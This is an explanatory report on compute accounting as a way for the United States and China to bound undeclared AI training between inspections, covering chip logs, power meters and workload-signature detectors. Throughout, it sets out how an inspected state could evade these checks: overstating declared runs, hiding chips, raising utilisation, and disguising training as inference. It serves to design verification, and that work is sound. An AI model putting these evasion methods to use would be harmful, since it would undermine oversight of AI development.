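# Compute accounting as a limit on undeclared AI model generations between inspections

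## Why the time between inspections matters

Compute accounting is a proposed way to check whether a country has trained AI models it did not declare. An inspecting state adds up all the computation the other country's AI chips performed over some period, subtracts the uses that country declared and could prove, and examines what is left. The idea comes from a small literature on how rival states, mainly the United States and China, could limit or disclose their most powerful AI systems without having to trust each other.

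Suppose two states agree to declare every large model they train. Inspectors from one state visit the other's data centres, check the declared models and find everything in order. They return three months later, and the chips have been running day and night in between. What undeclared models could the inspected state have trained in that time?

The time between inspections matters, first, because computation accumulates. The usual unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour. A state with 100,000 chips can use 2.4 million chip-hours a day, or 216 million in 90 days. If the accounts leave five per cent unexplained regardless of the gap, that amounts to about 11 million chip-hours after three months and about 44 million after a year.

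The time between inspections also matters because inspectors may not discover a violation until after the model has been trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which set out much of this approach, points out that once someone has trained a model in breach of an agreement, they can spread copies of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) that nobody can detect. Inspectors who find an undeclared missile can insist on watching its destruction, but if they find traces of an undeclared training run a week after it ended, they can prove the violation while the inspected state still has the model.

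### What the chips are doing

A large language model goes through two stages of training before anyone uses it. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token, or fragment of text, across trillions of tokens, and adjusts its weights after every batch. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers, until it follows instructions and does useful work. During inference, chips run the finished model to answer users' requests, and the weights don't change.

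These categories overlap more than their names suggest. In much post-training now, the model attempts a problem many times, and whatever led to the successful attempts is then strengthened. The attempts themselves are inference. All of this work can run on the same chips. As Shavit notes, even two training runs with opposite purposes need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. So an inspector who counts servers learns how much computation the state could have done, but very little about what it did.

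Analysts compare workloads by counting FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. An Nvidia H100, often used as the reference chip, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Real workloads fall well short of this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak they achieve is called utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, a plausible figure for a large training run, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

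Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours, or roughly 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six FLOP per weight per token, so these chips could pre-train a model with 400 billion weights on 13 trillion tokens between inspections.

### Why count chips

A new model also takes data, algorithms and skilled people, and an inspector could in principle keep accounts of any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND and others, compares compute accounting with the alternatives on how specialised each resource is and how large its physical footprint is. Chips are suited to accounting because they are specialised and have a large physical footprint.

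Training data is hard for inspectors to track. Thirteen trillion tokens of text take up about 50 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives, and the same collection can train a secret model as well as a declared one. An algorithm can be even smaller. An improvement that halves the cost of a training run may be a page of mathematics, and anyone who understands it can use it elsewhere. Researchers are easier to see, but nobody can meter their work, and a headcount means less as AI systems take over more of the research.

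Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, plus the buildings, power and cooling to run them. Shavit observes that these requirements confine such training mostly to sizable organisations. A state can stockpile uranium for years and use it in a month, but it can't save a chip's idle hours for later. The chip-hours it uses between inspections therefore cannot exceed its number of chips multiplied by the time elapsed, whatever it claims about how it used them.

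Even so, chips are not easy to count. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The United States had by then been restricting the sale of advanced chips to China for four years. Shavit conceded in 2023 that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, that many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to locate the ones without them. A training run small enough to fit on those chips could escape the accounts altogether.

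### From chip logs to a balance sheet

Shavit describes a contest between a "Prover", who owns the chips, and a "Verifier", who wants to know how they were used. He assumes that the Prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. This is reasonable for a state that values the agreement but wants an advantage, though not for one that is ready to withdraw.

In his scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the chip's memory. During training, that copy contains a piece of the model. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate saved states. Inspectors draw a random sample of chips, and for each saved piece of a model the owner has to produce the transcript it came from. The two sides then repeat parts of the training, under conditions that keep the model confidential, to check that the transcript leads to that piece.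 The countries that make chips track where each one goes, so that the owner cannot keep a second stock that inspectors don't sample.

Inspectors can check a sample of chips because a large run leaves traces on many of them. If an illegal run used one chip in every hundred, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors can therefore reconstruct several months of activity without having been present.

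Much of the later work builds on one step in this argument. It is hard to prove directly that an illegitimate run did not happen, so Shavit's owner proves it in part by showing what the chips were doing. If legitimate runs account for all of their activity, the chips had no capacity left for an illegitimate one. Shavit's precedent is nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, and since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 the International Atomic Energy Agency has had the job of checking which. He also cites the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in exchange for certainty about the American ones.

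Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rules require. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, which means accounting for all activity at known data centres and making sure that no hidden ones exist. Compute accounting covers the known data centres. In one version, inspectors re-run portions of the declared work on a separate, trusted set of machines, then check whether the declared work adds up to the total that instruments such as power meters indicate.

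The two tasks depend on each other more than the scheme suggests, because the total is informative only if the entries that explain it are accurate. If a state declares a real training run but claims it took twice the computation it needed, it gains enough chip time for a second run of the same size without hiding any power use from the meter.

A state could also hide computation by raising utilisation above the level inspectors assume. If they assume that a workload runs at 40 per cent and the state's engineers reach 50, the same chip-hours yield a quarter more computation than inspectors calculate. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation, and its physical signature, among the unsolved research problems. They expect that states could get around the technical methods, whether built into chips or attached to them, until there is substantial progress on such problems.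 Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

The method covers large-scale use, meaning thousands of chips for multiple months. A run of that size is about as long as the gap between quarterly visits, so it could start after one visit and finish just before the next. If a state can do the same work with fewer chips or in fewer weeks, that work comes closer to the limit of what the method can detect.

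### How quickly models now follow one another

At the current pace of releases, one developer can put out several models in about three months. The American developer Anthropic published its system card, a safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, had scored Claude Opus 5 by 24 July. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. That last release came 105 days after the system card. An inspector who had approved the June models and returned in late September would have had three more Anthropic models to examine.

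That sequence does not show that Anthropic trained a new model from scratch every five weeks, because a release may be a fresh pre-training run, an older model with several more weeks of post-training, or a smaller model that learned from a larger one. These require vastly different amounts of compute. Releases can also understate progress, since a developer may hold back a major advance for months, and a state that trains a model in secret will not announce it. An inspecting state needs to limit new *generations*, meaning models that materially advance on their predecessors, and how it defines them matters a good deal. Still, the release dates are a good reason not to treat three months between inspections as a short time.

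### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty of this kind exists, and the public commitments between Washington and Beijing do not include inspection of each other's AI training.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the subject. Both texts mention exchanging views on risks and benefits. An incident channel depends on each side choosing to report, while compute accounting is meant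 for cases where one side does not want to report.

Chinese commentary on the next round of talks went a little further. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed agreeing on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it fails to report them. That would at least create an obligation with consequences, but it would cover accidents, not training. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

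Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next session of the US-China AI dialogue. It remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day and, if so, what they agreed.

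People who follow the talks do not expect much more from them soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in remarks The Straits Times published before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two presidents' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

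Baker and colleagues argue for working on verification anyway. Political will can arrive suddenly, and they cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks after which even rivals cooperated quickly. Building verification tools takes longer, and they argue that the research done beforehand will determine whether governments then have tested tools or a few early prototypes.

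## The bound and its premises

Once an inspecting state has finished its accounts, it has a figure for the computation it can't explain. Whether that figure is alarming depends on what a new model costs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too little is left over for a violation. The same reasoning can produce a count:

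N ≤ (R + H) / C

N is the number of undeclared model generations that the inspected state could have completed in one inspection interval. R, the unexplained remainder, is the computation at declared sites that verified uses don't cover, including an allowance for measurement error. H is the computation that hidden chips, meaning AI chips outside the declared sites, could have performed in that interval. C is the least computation the state would need to produce one new generation. R, H and C are all in FLOP, so N has no units.

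R and H are added together because a state could split its secret work between declared sites and hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest judging an inspection scheme by its weakest part, since a cheating state would choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. They concede that this rule of thumb misses a state that combines a little unexplained time at declared sites with a modest number of hidden chips, and they suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each route. Adding R to H accounts for this combination directly, but it assumes the state can pool scattered chip-hours into one usable training run. A cautious inspector would make that assumption, because Scher and Thiergart expect progress in distributed training, in which separate clusters work on the same model, to make pooling easier.

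### An example with assumed figures

Suppose the inspected state declares one million H100-equivalents. Each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, and inspectors return after 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The chips will have performed

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

If verified uses leave five per cent of this unexplained, R is about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If a generation takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and there are no hidden chips, N is at most about 0.31.

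All of these inputs are assumptions, some better grounded than others. One million H100-equivalents would be a large but possible holding. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative world total at more than 15 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, although that figure counts chips of varying power.

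A chip's peak speed depends on the precision of its arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That speed is nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, about twice the figure in the example. If the state could run everything in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, R would double and N would rise to about 0.62.

The compute assumed for one generation is that of the largest training run Epoch AI lists as known, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. The five per cent remainder is a guess. Nobody can yet say what remainder a real inspection would leave, because much of the equipment that would measure it is still unbuilt or untested.

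### The five premises

The bound depends on five premises. The table shows how wrong each would have to be for N to reach one in the example, if the other four held.

| Premise | Error that brings N to one |
|---|---|
| Inspectors know the total computation at declared sites within a stated error | The true total is 11% above the measured total, beyond the error they allowed for |
| Declared uses are truly what the state says they are | 12% of the computation that inspectors accepted as verified went to something else |
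| Hidden chips do not exceed the assumed number | The state has about 111,000 hidden H100-equivalents, where inspectors assumed none |
| A generation costs at least C | A generation costs 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP or less |
| C does not fall faster than inspectors assume | C falls by 69% before the state starts its run |

Smaller errors can together push N above one. This happens if the total is four per cent too low, four per cent of the verified uses are false and the state has 40,000 hidden chips, even though no single error looks serious.

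An error in the total breaks the bound only if inspectors have measured too little. If their chip logs or power meters miss some computation, the real R is larger than the one they calculate. If they measure too much, the bound still holds, but it is looser than it needs to be, and an honest state has to explain computation that never happened. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that states may also stop trusting chip monitoring merely because they think subversion is likely. They might then demand to see every workload in full, or insist on switching the chips off.

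The premise about declared uses can fail even when the declared training run took place. During training, chips often repeat calculations because that takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. If inspectors count only the smaller figure, a third of the chips' work goes unexplained although nobody cheated. If they count the larger one, a state could overstate its runs by claiming repetition that never happened. Suppose a state in the example declared a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and falsely claimed half as much again for repetition. It could then hide 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of other work, and the inspectors would calculate N as 0.31 when the correct value was 0.81.

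Hidden chips are harder to estimate because inspectors have no meter to read. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips worldwide remain unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. They think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. In the example, 10,000 hidden chips would raise N to 0.37, and a single site with 100,000 would raise it to 0.93, using up nearly all the margin that the accounts had left.

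The state could have acquired these chips without smuggling them. Barnett suggests that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that they may refuse to let anyone track chips in sensitive military data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a country outside the agreement could also rent out its chips. Inspectors would have to include that rented computation in H, even though the hardware never enters the inspected state.

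The example's most generous assumption for the inspecting state is its value of C. C should be the least compute a generation could need, but the example uses the compute of the largest known run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure it marks as speculative, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.4 × 10^25, within a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. If inspectors took the Opus figure as C, N would be about 1.04. With the Sonnet figure, it would be about 4.6. The chip measurements are the same in all these cases, so whether inspectors conclude that a secret generation was possible depends entirely on how much compute they believe a model needs.

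A new generation does not have to use more computation than the last. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, though it probably used more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments. A state might run such experiments as declared research and hide only the final run. The experiments would then appear in the verified part of the accounts, and C would have to cover only the final run.

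Models that learn from other models raise a similar problem. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, discuss how to count a model's computation for laws that apply above a set amount. They want developers to include the training of abandoned versions and of any "teacher" model from which the new one learned. Otherwise a developer could understate the resources used to build a model. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the teacher model.

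Their rule makes sense for a legal threshold, but an inspector who used it to set C could badly underestimate N. If the inspected state already has a strong declared model, its secret project can use that model as a teacher without repeating the computation used to train it. The project can also start from someone else's open model, whose computation Casper and colleagues would mostly exclude from the count anyway. C must therefore be the *additional* computation the state needs, given everything it can already use.

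That amount also shrinks over time, so a value of C that was right at one visit may be too high by the next. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Partly for this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agreement led by the United States and China restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. A lower C also makes the premise about hidden chips harder to defend, since the state would need only a smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the required computation drops.

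### What a value below one means

N is an upper limit on the number of undeclared generations that were possible. If the premises hold, an N of 0.31 means that the inspected state could not have completed an undeclared generation from scratch in those 90 days. It does not mean that the state trained a third of a model, or that there is a 31 per cent chance that it cheated. Because R includes the allowance for measurement error, a fully compliant state could produce the same result.

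A value above one does not prove cheating either. With the same five per cent unexplained, a state with 3.2 million H100-equivalents would have an N of one, and a state with ten million would have an N of 3.1, even if both were honest. The inspecting state would learn only that its accounts were too coarse to rule out a secret generation. It would have no grounds for an accusation, but it could try to explain more of the computation or inspect again sooner.

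The words "from scratch" matter because a developer can save an unfinished model and resume training later. At the rate in the example, four intervals would leave 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained, which is more than one generation requires. An inspecting state that found 0.31 of a generation unexplained at every visit and reset its count to zero each time could miss a run that took most of a year.

### Claims that need different evidence

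Whether a low N rules out a large undeclared training run depends on what the agreement counts as large. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. In the example, R is big enough for about 155 runs of 10^24 FLOP, so a state could break that agreement many times while N stayed at 0.31. Conversely, keeping every run below the limit would not prevent a new generation if a state could reach one through several smaller runs.

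Inspectors can also check for large training runs without tallying compute. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing chips into groups, of 128 for example, and limiting the data that can pass between them. The connections would be fast enough to carry a finished model's text answers but too slow to train a large model efficiently across groups. Inspectors could then rule out the use of those chips in a large training run without knowing exactly what the chips were doing, although better distributed training methods might defeat the restriction.

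A limit on how many chips a state may own is a separate claim, and in one respect it is easier to check. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors need a declaration of ownership and assurance that there are no large hidden clusters, but don't need to know how anyone uses the chips. In the example, a state that complied with a cap of one million H100-equivalents could devote all of them to secret training, giving it enough computation for about six generations in 90 days.

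Compute accounting does not establish that a state's models are safe. Baker and colleagues stress that even if inspectors can verify that a developer stayed under a compute limit, someone still has to determine whether that limit addresses the danger. A declared model with complete records may still be capable of serious harm, and running it takes far less hardware than training it did. According to Barnett, a frontier model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a single cluster of only a few.

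## Measuring total computation from chip logs and energy data

The bound's first premise is that inspectors know how much computation a state's chips performed. They need this total before they can ask what the chips were doing, and they can estimate it from the logs that chips keep of their own work and from the electricity the chips use.

### What a chip log contains

A chip log lists the jobs a chip has run. In the version that Baker and colleagues sketch, each entry records whether a job was training or inference, where the model's weights and data were in memory, and how many chip-hours the job took. The chip's firmware and operating system write these entries. The inspected state controls the building where the chip runs, and one of its own companies may have designed the chip, so inspectors need a reason to believe the entries.

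Secure boot gives inspectors some reason to trust a chip's logs. This security feature, already common, should stop a chip from starting unless its system software carries an approved digital signature. If it works, the operator can't swap the logging software for a version that leaves jobs out. The software then signs each log entry with a private key that the operator can't read, so any later edit would invalidate the signature. The operator could still withhold a whole entry, so the chip also stores a running count of its entries, which inspectors compare with the number they receive.

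The chips need physical protection too. Tamper-evident enclosures show marks if someone has opened them, and sealed cameras watch the racks while inspectors are away. Neither prevents tampering, so inspectors still have to come back and examine a random sample.

The chip's vendor normally approves the software, but a Chinese inspector would be unlikely to accept Nvidia in that role. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the vendor's signing keys and giving the inspecting side the authority to approve software.

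None of these protections is dependable yet. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips, or in the next generation, are robust. Individual researchers with small budgets have bypassed leading companies' hardware security several times. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. Nvidia's AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions, which would be simpler to protect than a general-purpose one. Stronger security can also slow a chip or delay its release, and chipmakers compete on speed and release dates.

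A flaw in finished hardware is usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors who distrust the designer could take sample chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the blueprints, but that is slow and expensive, and the company would have to disclose its designs. For now, a signed log from such a chip is still a detailed self-report by the inspected state, so inspectors need a measurement from outside the chip to compare it with.

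### Model operations and hardware operations

Any such comparison runs into the fact that there are two ways to count an operation. Model operations are the ones a training run needs in principle, each counted once. Hardware operations are all those the chips perform, including repeated calculations. Each has its own measure of utilisation:

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) = model operations / (peak operations per hour × chip-hours)

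Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) = hardware operations / (peak operations per hour × chip-hours)

In the earlier example, where a run was declared at 10^25 FLOP but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, an MFU of 40 per cent would mean an HFU of 60 per cent. Inference rarely requires chips to repeat calculations, so the two measures are normally the same.

Every operation uses electricity, even a repeated one, so a power meter tracks hardware operations. Published estimates of training compute generally count model operations, so the 40 per cent in the running example is best read as an MFU. An inspector who compares a meter reading with a declared training run has to convert one count into the other.

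Neither measure is visible from outside. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the hardware, the type of work and how well the code is written. They propose three workarounds.

### Counting chip-hours and assuming efficient use

The simplest method avoids measuring operations at all. Inspectors count how many hours each chip was active, for example with an electricity meter on the supply to each server. The meter needn't be precise, because it only has to show whether the chips were working. Inspectors then calculate how many chip-hours each declared job should have taken:

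Chip-hours explained = declared model operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)

An H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 40 per cent, a declared run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 347 million chip-hours. The million chips in the example provide 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, so the state would need several more jobs of that size to account for the rest.

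The chip-hour total is reliable, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the assumed MFU. Suppose inspectors assume 40 per cent, but the state's engineers secretly reach 45 per cent. The declared work then uses one-ninth fewer chip-hours than the accounts allow for. Together with the five per cent already unexplained, these spare chip-hours could yield about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the higher utilisation. The five-point increase in MFU therefore raises N from 0.31 to about 1.09.

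Inspectors can protect themselves by assuming the highest MFU that anyone could plausibly achieve, but an honest state with ordinary engineers will then seem to have used more chip time than its declared work required. If inspectors assume 45 per cent and the state achieves 40, a ninth of the time it spent on declared work appears unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a state run its chips more efficiently, possibly in exchange for some of the savings. A rival may not want to transfer technology in this way, although they point out that training runs already commonly reach about half the theoretical peak, which limits the possible gain.

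The peak figure comes from the manufacturer, which may belong to the inspected state. Inspectors could test unfamiliar chips against ones they know, or examine the circuits directly.

### Converting electricity into operations

The second method estimates hardware operations from power draw. In symbols:

Total hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P(t) is the power in watts at time t, and e(t) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule at that moment. Inspectors add up the product over the whole interval and compare it with what the declared work explains:

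Hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU / MFU)

The ratio HFU/MFU is the credit a state gets for repeated calculations. Setting it to one, the strictest choice, gives no credit. An agreement could also forbid repeating calculations, but this would substantially reduce efficiency. For training, the strict versions of the two methods are also inconsistent. Setting the ratio to one assumes that no calculations are repeated, while a strict count of chip-hours assumes that the state trains as fast as possible, which usually involves repeating them.

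If meters at the declared sites in the example record 2.1 million megawatt-hours in 90 days, the sites used about 7.6 × 10^15 joules, at 3.6 × 10^9 joules per megawatt-hour. Some of that energy went to cooling, power conversion and server parts other than the chips. If the sites use 1.4 joules for each joule that reaches a chip, the chips received 5.4 × 10^15 joules. An H100 that draws its rated maximum of 700 watts and runs at 40 per cent of its peak performs about 5.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. Multiplying this by the energy the chips received gives 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, the same total as before.

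That agreement depends on the inputs. With the meter reading and the chips' power draw held constant, the total moves as follows.

| Assumption changed | Total from the same 2.1 million MWh |
|---|---|
| None (40% utilisation, 16-bit arithmetic, 1.4 joules per chip joule) | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Utilisation of 30% | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Utilisation of 50% | 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 8-bit arithmetic, with twice the peak speed | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
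| 1.6 joules per chip joule (more cooling) | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1.2 joules per chip joule (less cooling) | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 30%, 16-bit and 1.6 joules together | 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 50%, 8-bit and 1.2 joules together | 9.0 × 10^27 FLOP |

The highest total is more than four times the lowest. Assumptions about cooling also affect the estimate. If inspectors assume that a data centre draws 1.4 joules for every joule its chips use, and the true figure is 1.2, the real total is 17 per cent above their estimate. An excess of 11 per cent was enough to break the bound. Inspectors could remove this error by metering the chips alone, but Baker and colleagues warn that this may mean redesigning servers and installing one sensor per chip. By contrast, a few standard meters can cover a whole data centre.

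### How accurate the instruments are

The electricity meter is the smallest problem. Under standard test conditions and at normal loads, a meter of accuracy class 0.5 may be wrong by up to 0.5 per cent, and one of class 0.2 by up to 0.2 per cent. An error of 0.5 per cent in the example's total is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the computation for one generation.

The power sensors built into GPUs are less reassuring. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia's sensors produce only about ten new readings a second, and software typically returned averages until a driver update in May 2023 added instantaneous values. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs, checked the built-in sensor against an external meter, and proposed a procedure for getting accurate readings. Nvidia documents a tolerance of 5 per cent for the power readings of some much older chips.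 An error of that size would be as large as the entire unexplained remainder in the example.

The same energy can support very different amounts of computation, a harder problem that better sensors would not solve. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide from a perfect meter. They measured energy use on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic changed the energy per operation by a factor of about 13.5. Changing the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two.

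Their result is a limit on hidden work, β, expressed as a share of what the machine could do at its peak speed on declared work:

β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

The first expression is an energy budget, where h is the share of the machine's capacity that declared work occupies, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly need. An operator who does the declared work efficiently can use the energy saved for hidden operations, each of which needs at least r_hidden. b covers uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws. The second expression is based on the machine's leftover time, multiplied by γ, the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. More declared work makes more energy available for hidden operations but leaves less time to run them, so the worst case is where the two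 expressions are equal.

If inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic, the values for the A100 are 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for r_high, 1.10 for r_low and 0.51 for r_hidden, with b about 0.26 and γ equal to 2. These give a worst-case β of 1.16, so a meter can't rule out hidden work that exceeds the machine's full declared capacity. Hidden work can exceed that capacity because it may use the faster 8-bit format. This limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every condition favours the operator at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without, and in the most extreme pair the hidden work was equal to 41 per cent of the machine's capacity.

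More information lowers the limit. If inspectors re-run the declared work on their own hardware and measure its energy use, β falls to 0.34. If they can also assume that hidden work resembles the layers of a real AI model rather than the lowest-energy arithmetic the chip can perform, β falls to 0.071. Ruling out the idle power of a cold chip lowers it further, to 0.059. All three reductions require knowing the clock speed at which the state's chips ran, because clock speed changes the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. No method of observing clock speed is ready for use, and without one β stays at about 1 even after the re-run.

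For the example's million chips at 40 per cent utilisation, the formula allows about 17 undeclared generations when inspectors have only a meter and a checked number format. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit arithmetic, as frontier training very probably would, the figure is about nine, and the meter does not rule out any computation that the chips had time to do. With every restriction in place, N is about 0.74. These numbers are only rough, because the measurements were taken on an older chip, one device at a time, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the limit to a whole facility. Still, the example's five per cent remainder looks optimistic for anyone relying mainly on power measurements.

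### Matching each workload's physical signature

The remaining method gives up on counting operations and looks at the pattern of activity. Inspectors again count active chip-hours, but now they accept only those in which the chips behaved as the declared work should:

Chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose measured signature matches that of a verified workload

A computing workload's signature might be the way its power use rises and falls or the rate at which it moves data. Training has a distinctive signature because in each step the chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Memory speed mostly limits the update, so the chip's power dips briefly. Inference has no backward pass or weight update.

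In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be detected from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. They also tried 20 families of disguise, each time testing the classifier on a family it had not learned from. Average accuracy on these unfamiliar disguises, including attacks designed around the classifier's weaknesses, was 92 per cent, but accuracy fell to 43 per cent on the hardest. The method assumes that the operator can't falsify the readings, so it depends on the same chip security as the logs.

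Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, they built a classifier that distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. They then disguised training in four ways. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when its training data did not include the disguise being tested. It detected the fourth, which mixes small weight updates into a stream of inference, between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

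Both experiments tested whether a chip was training. Matching signatures requires a stricter test of whether the chip is doing what the state declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports such a test on an H200. The detector was trained only on recordings of permitted work (inference and idle time) and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

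At one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a million separately monitored chips would produce about 114,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, which is weak evidence, and the model had only 168 million weights, so the figure mostly shows that the method is far from ready for use across a whole country. The method also depends on reference recordings that cover all permitted work and contain no training. When Kimpson left out a type of permitted work entirely, the detector raised alarms almost constantly, which made the fault obvious. When the recordings included some training, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

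More importantly for compute accounting, this experiment allowed no training, whereas the states in the example may train as long as they declare it. Inspectors would have to distinguish a declared training run from an undeclared one that may have nearly the same rhythm. Baker and colleagues also worry that a state might fit a declared job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature.

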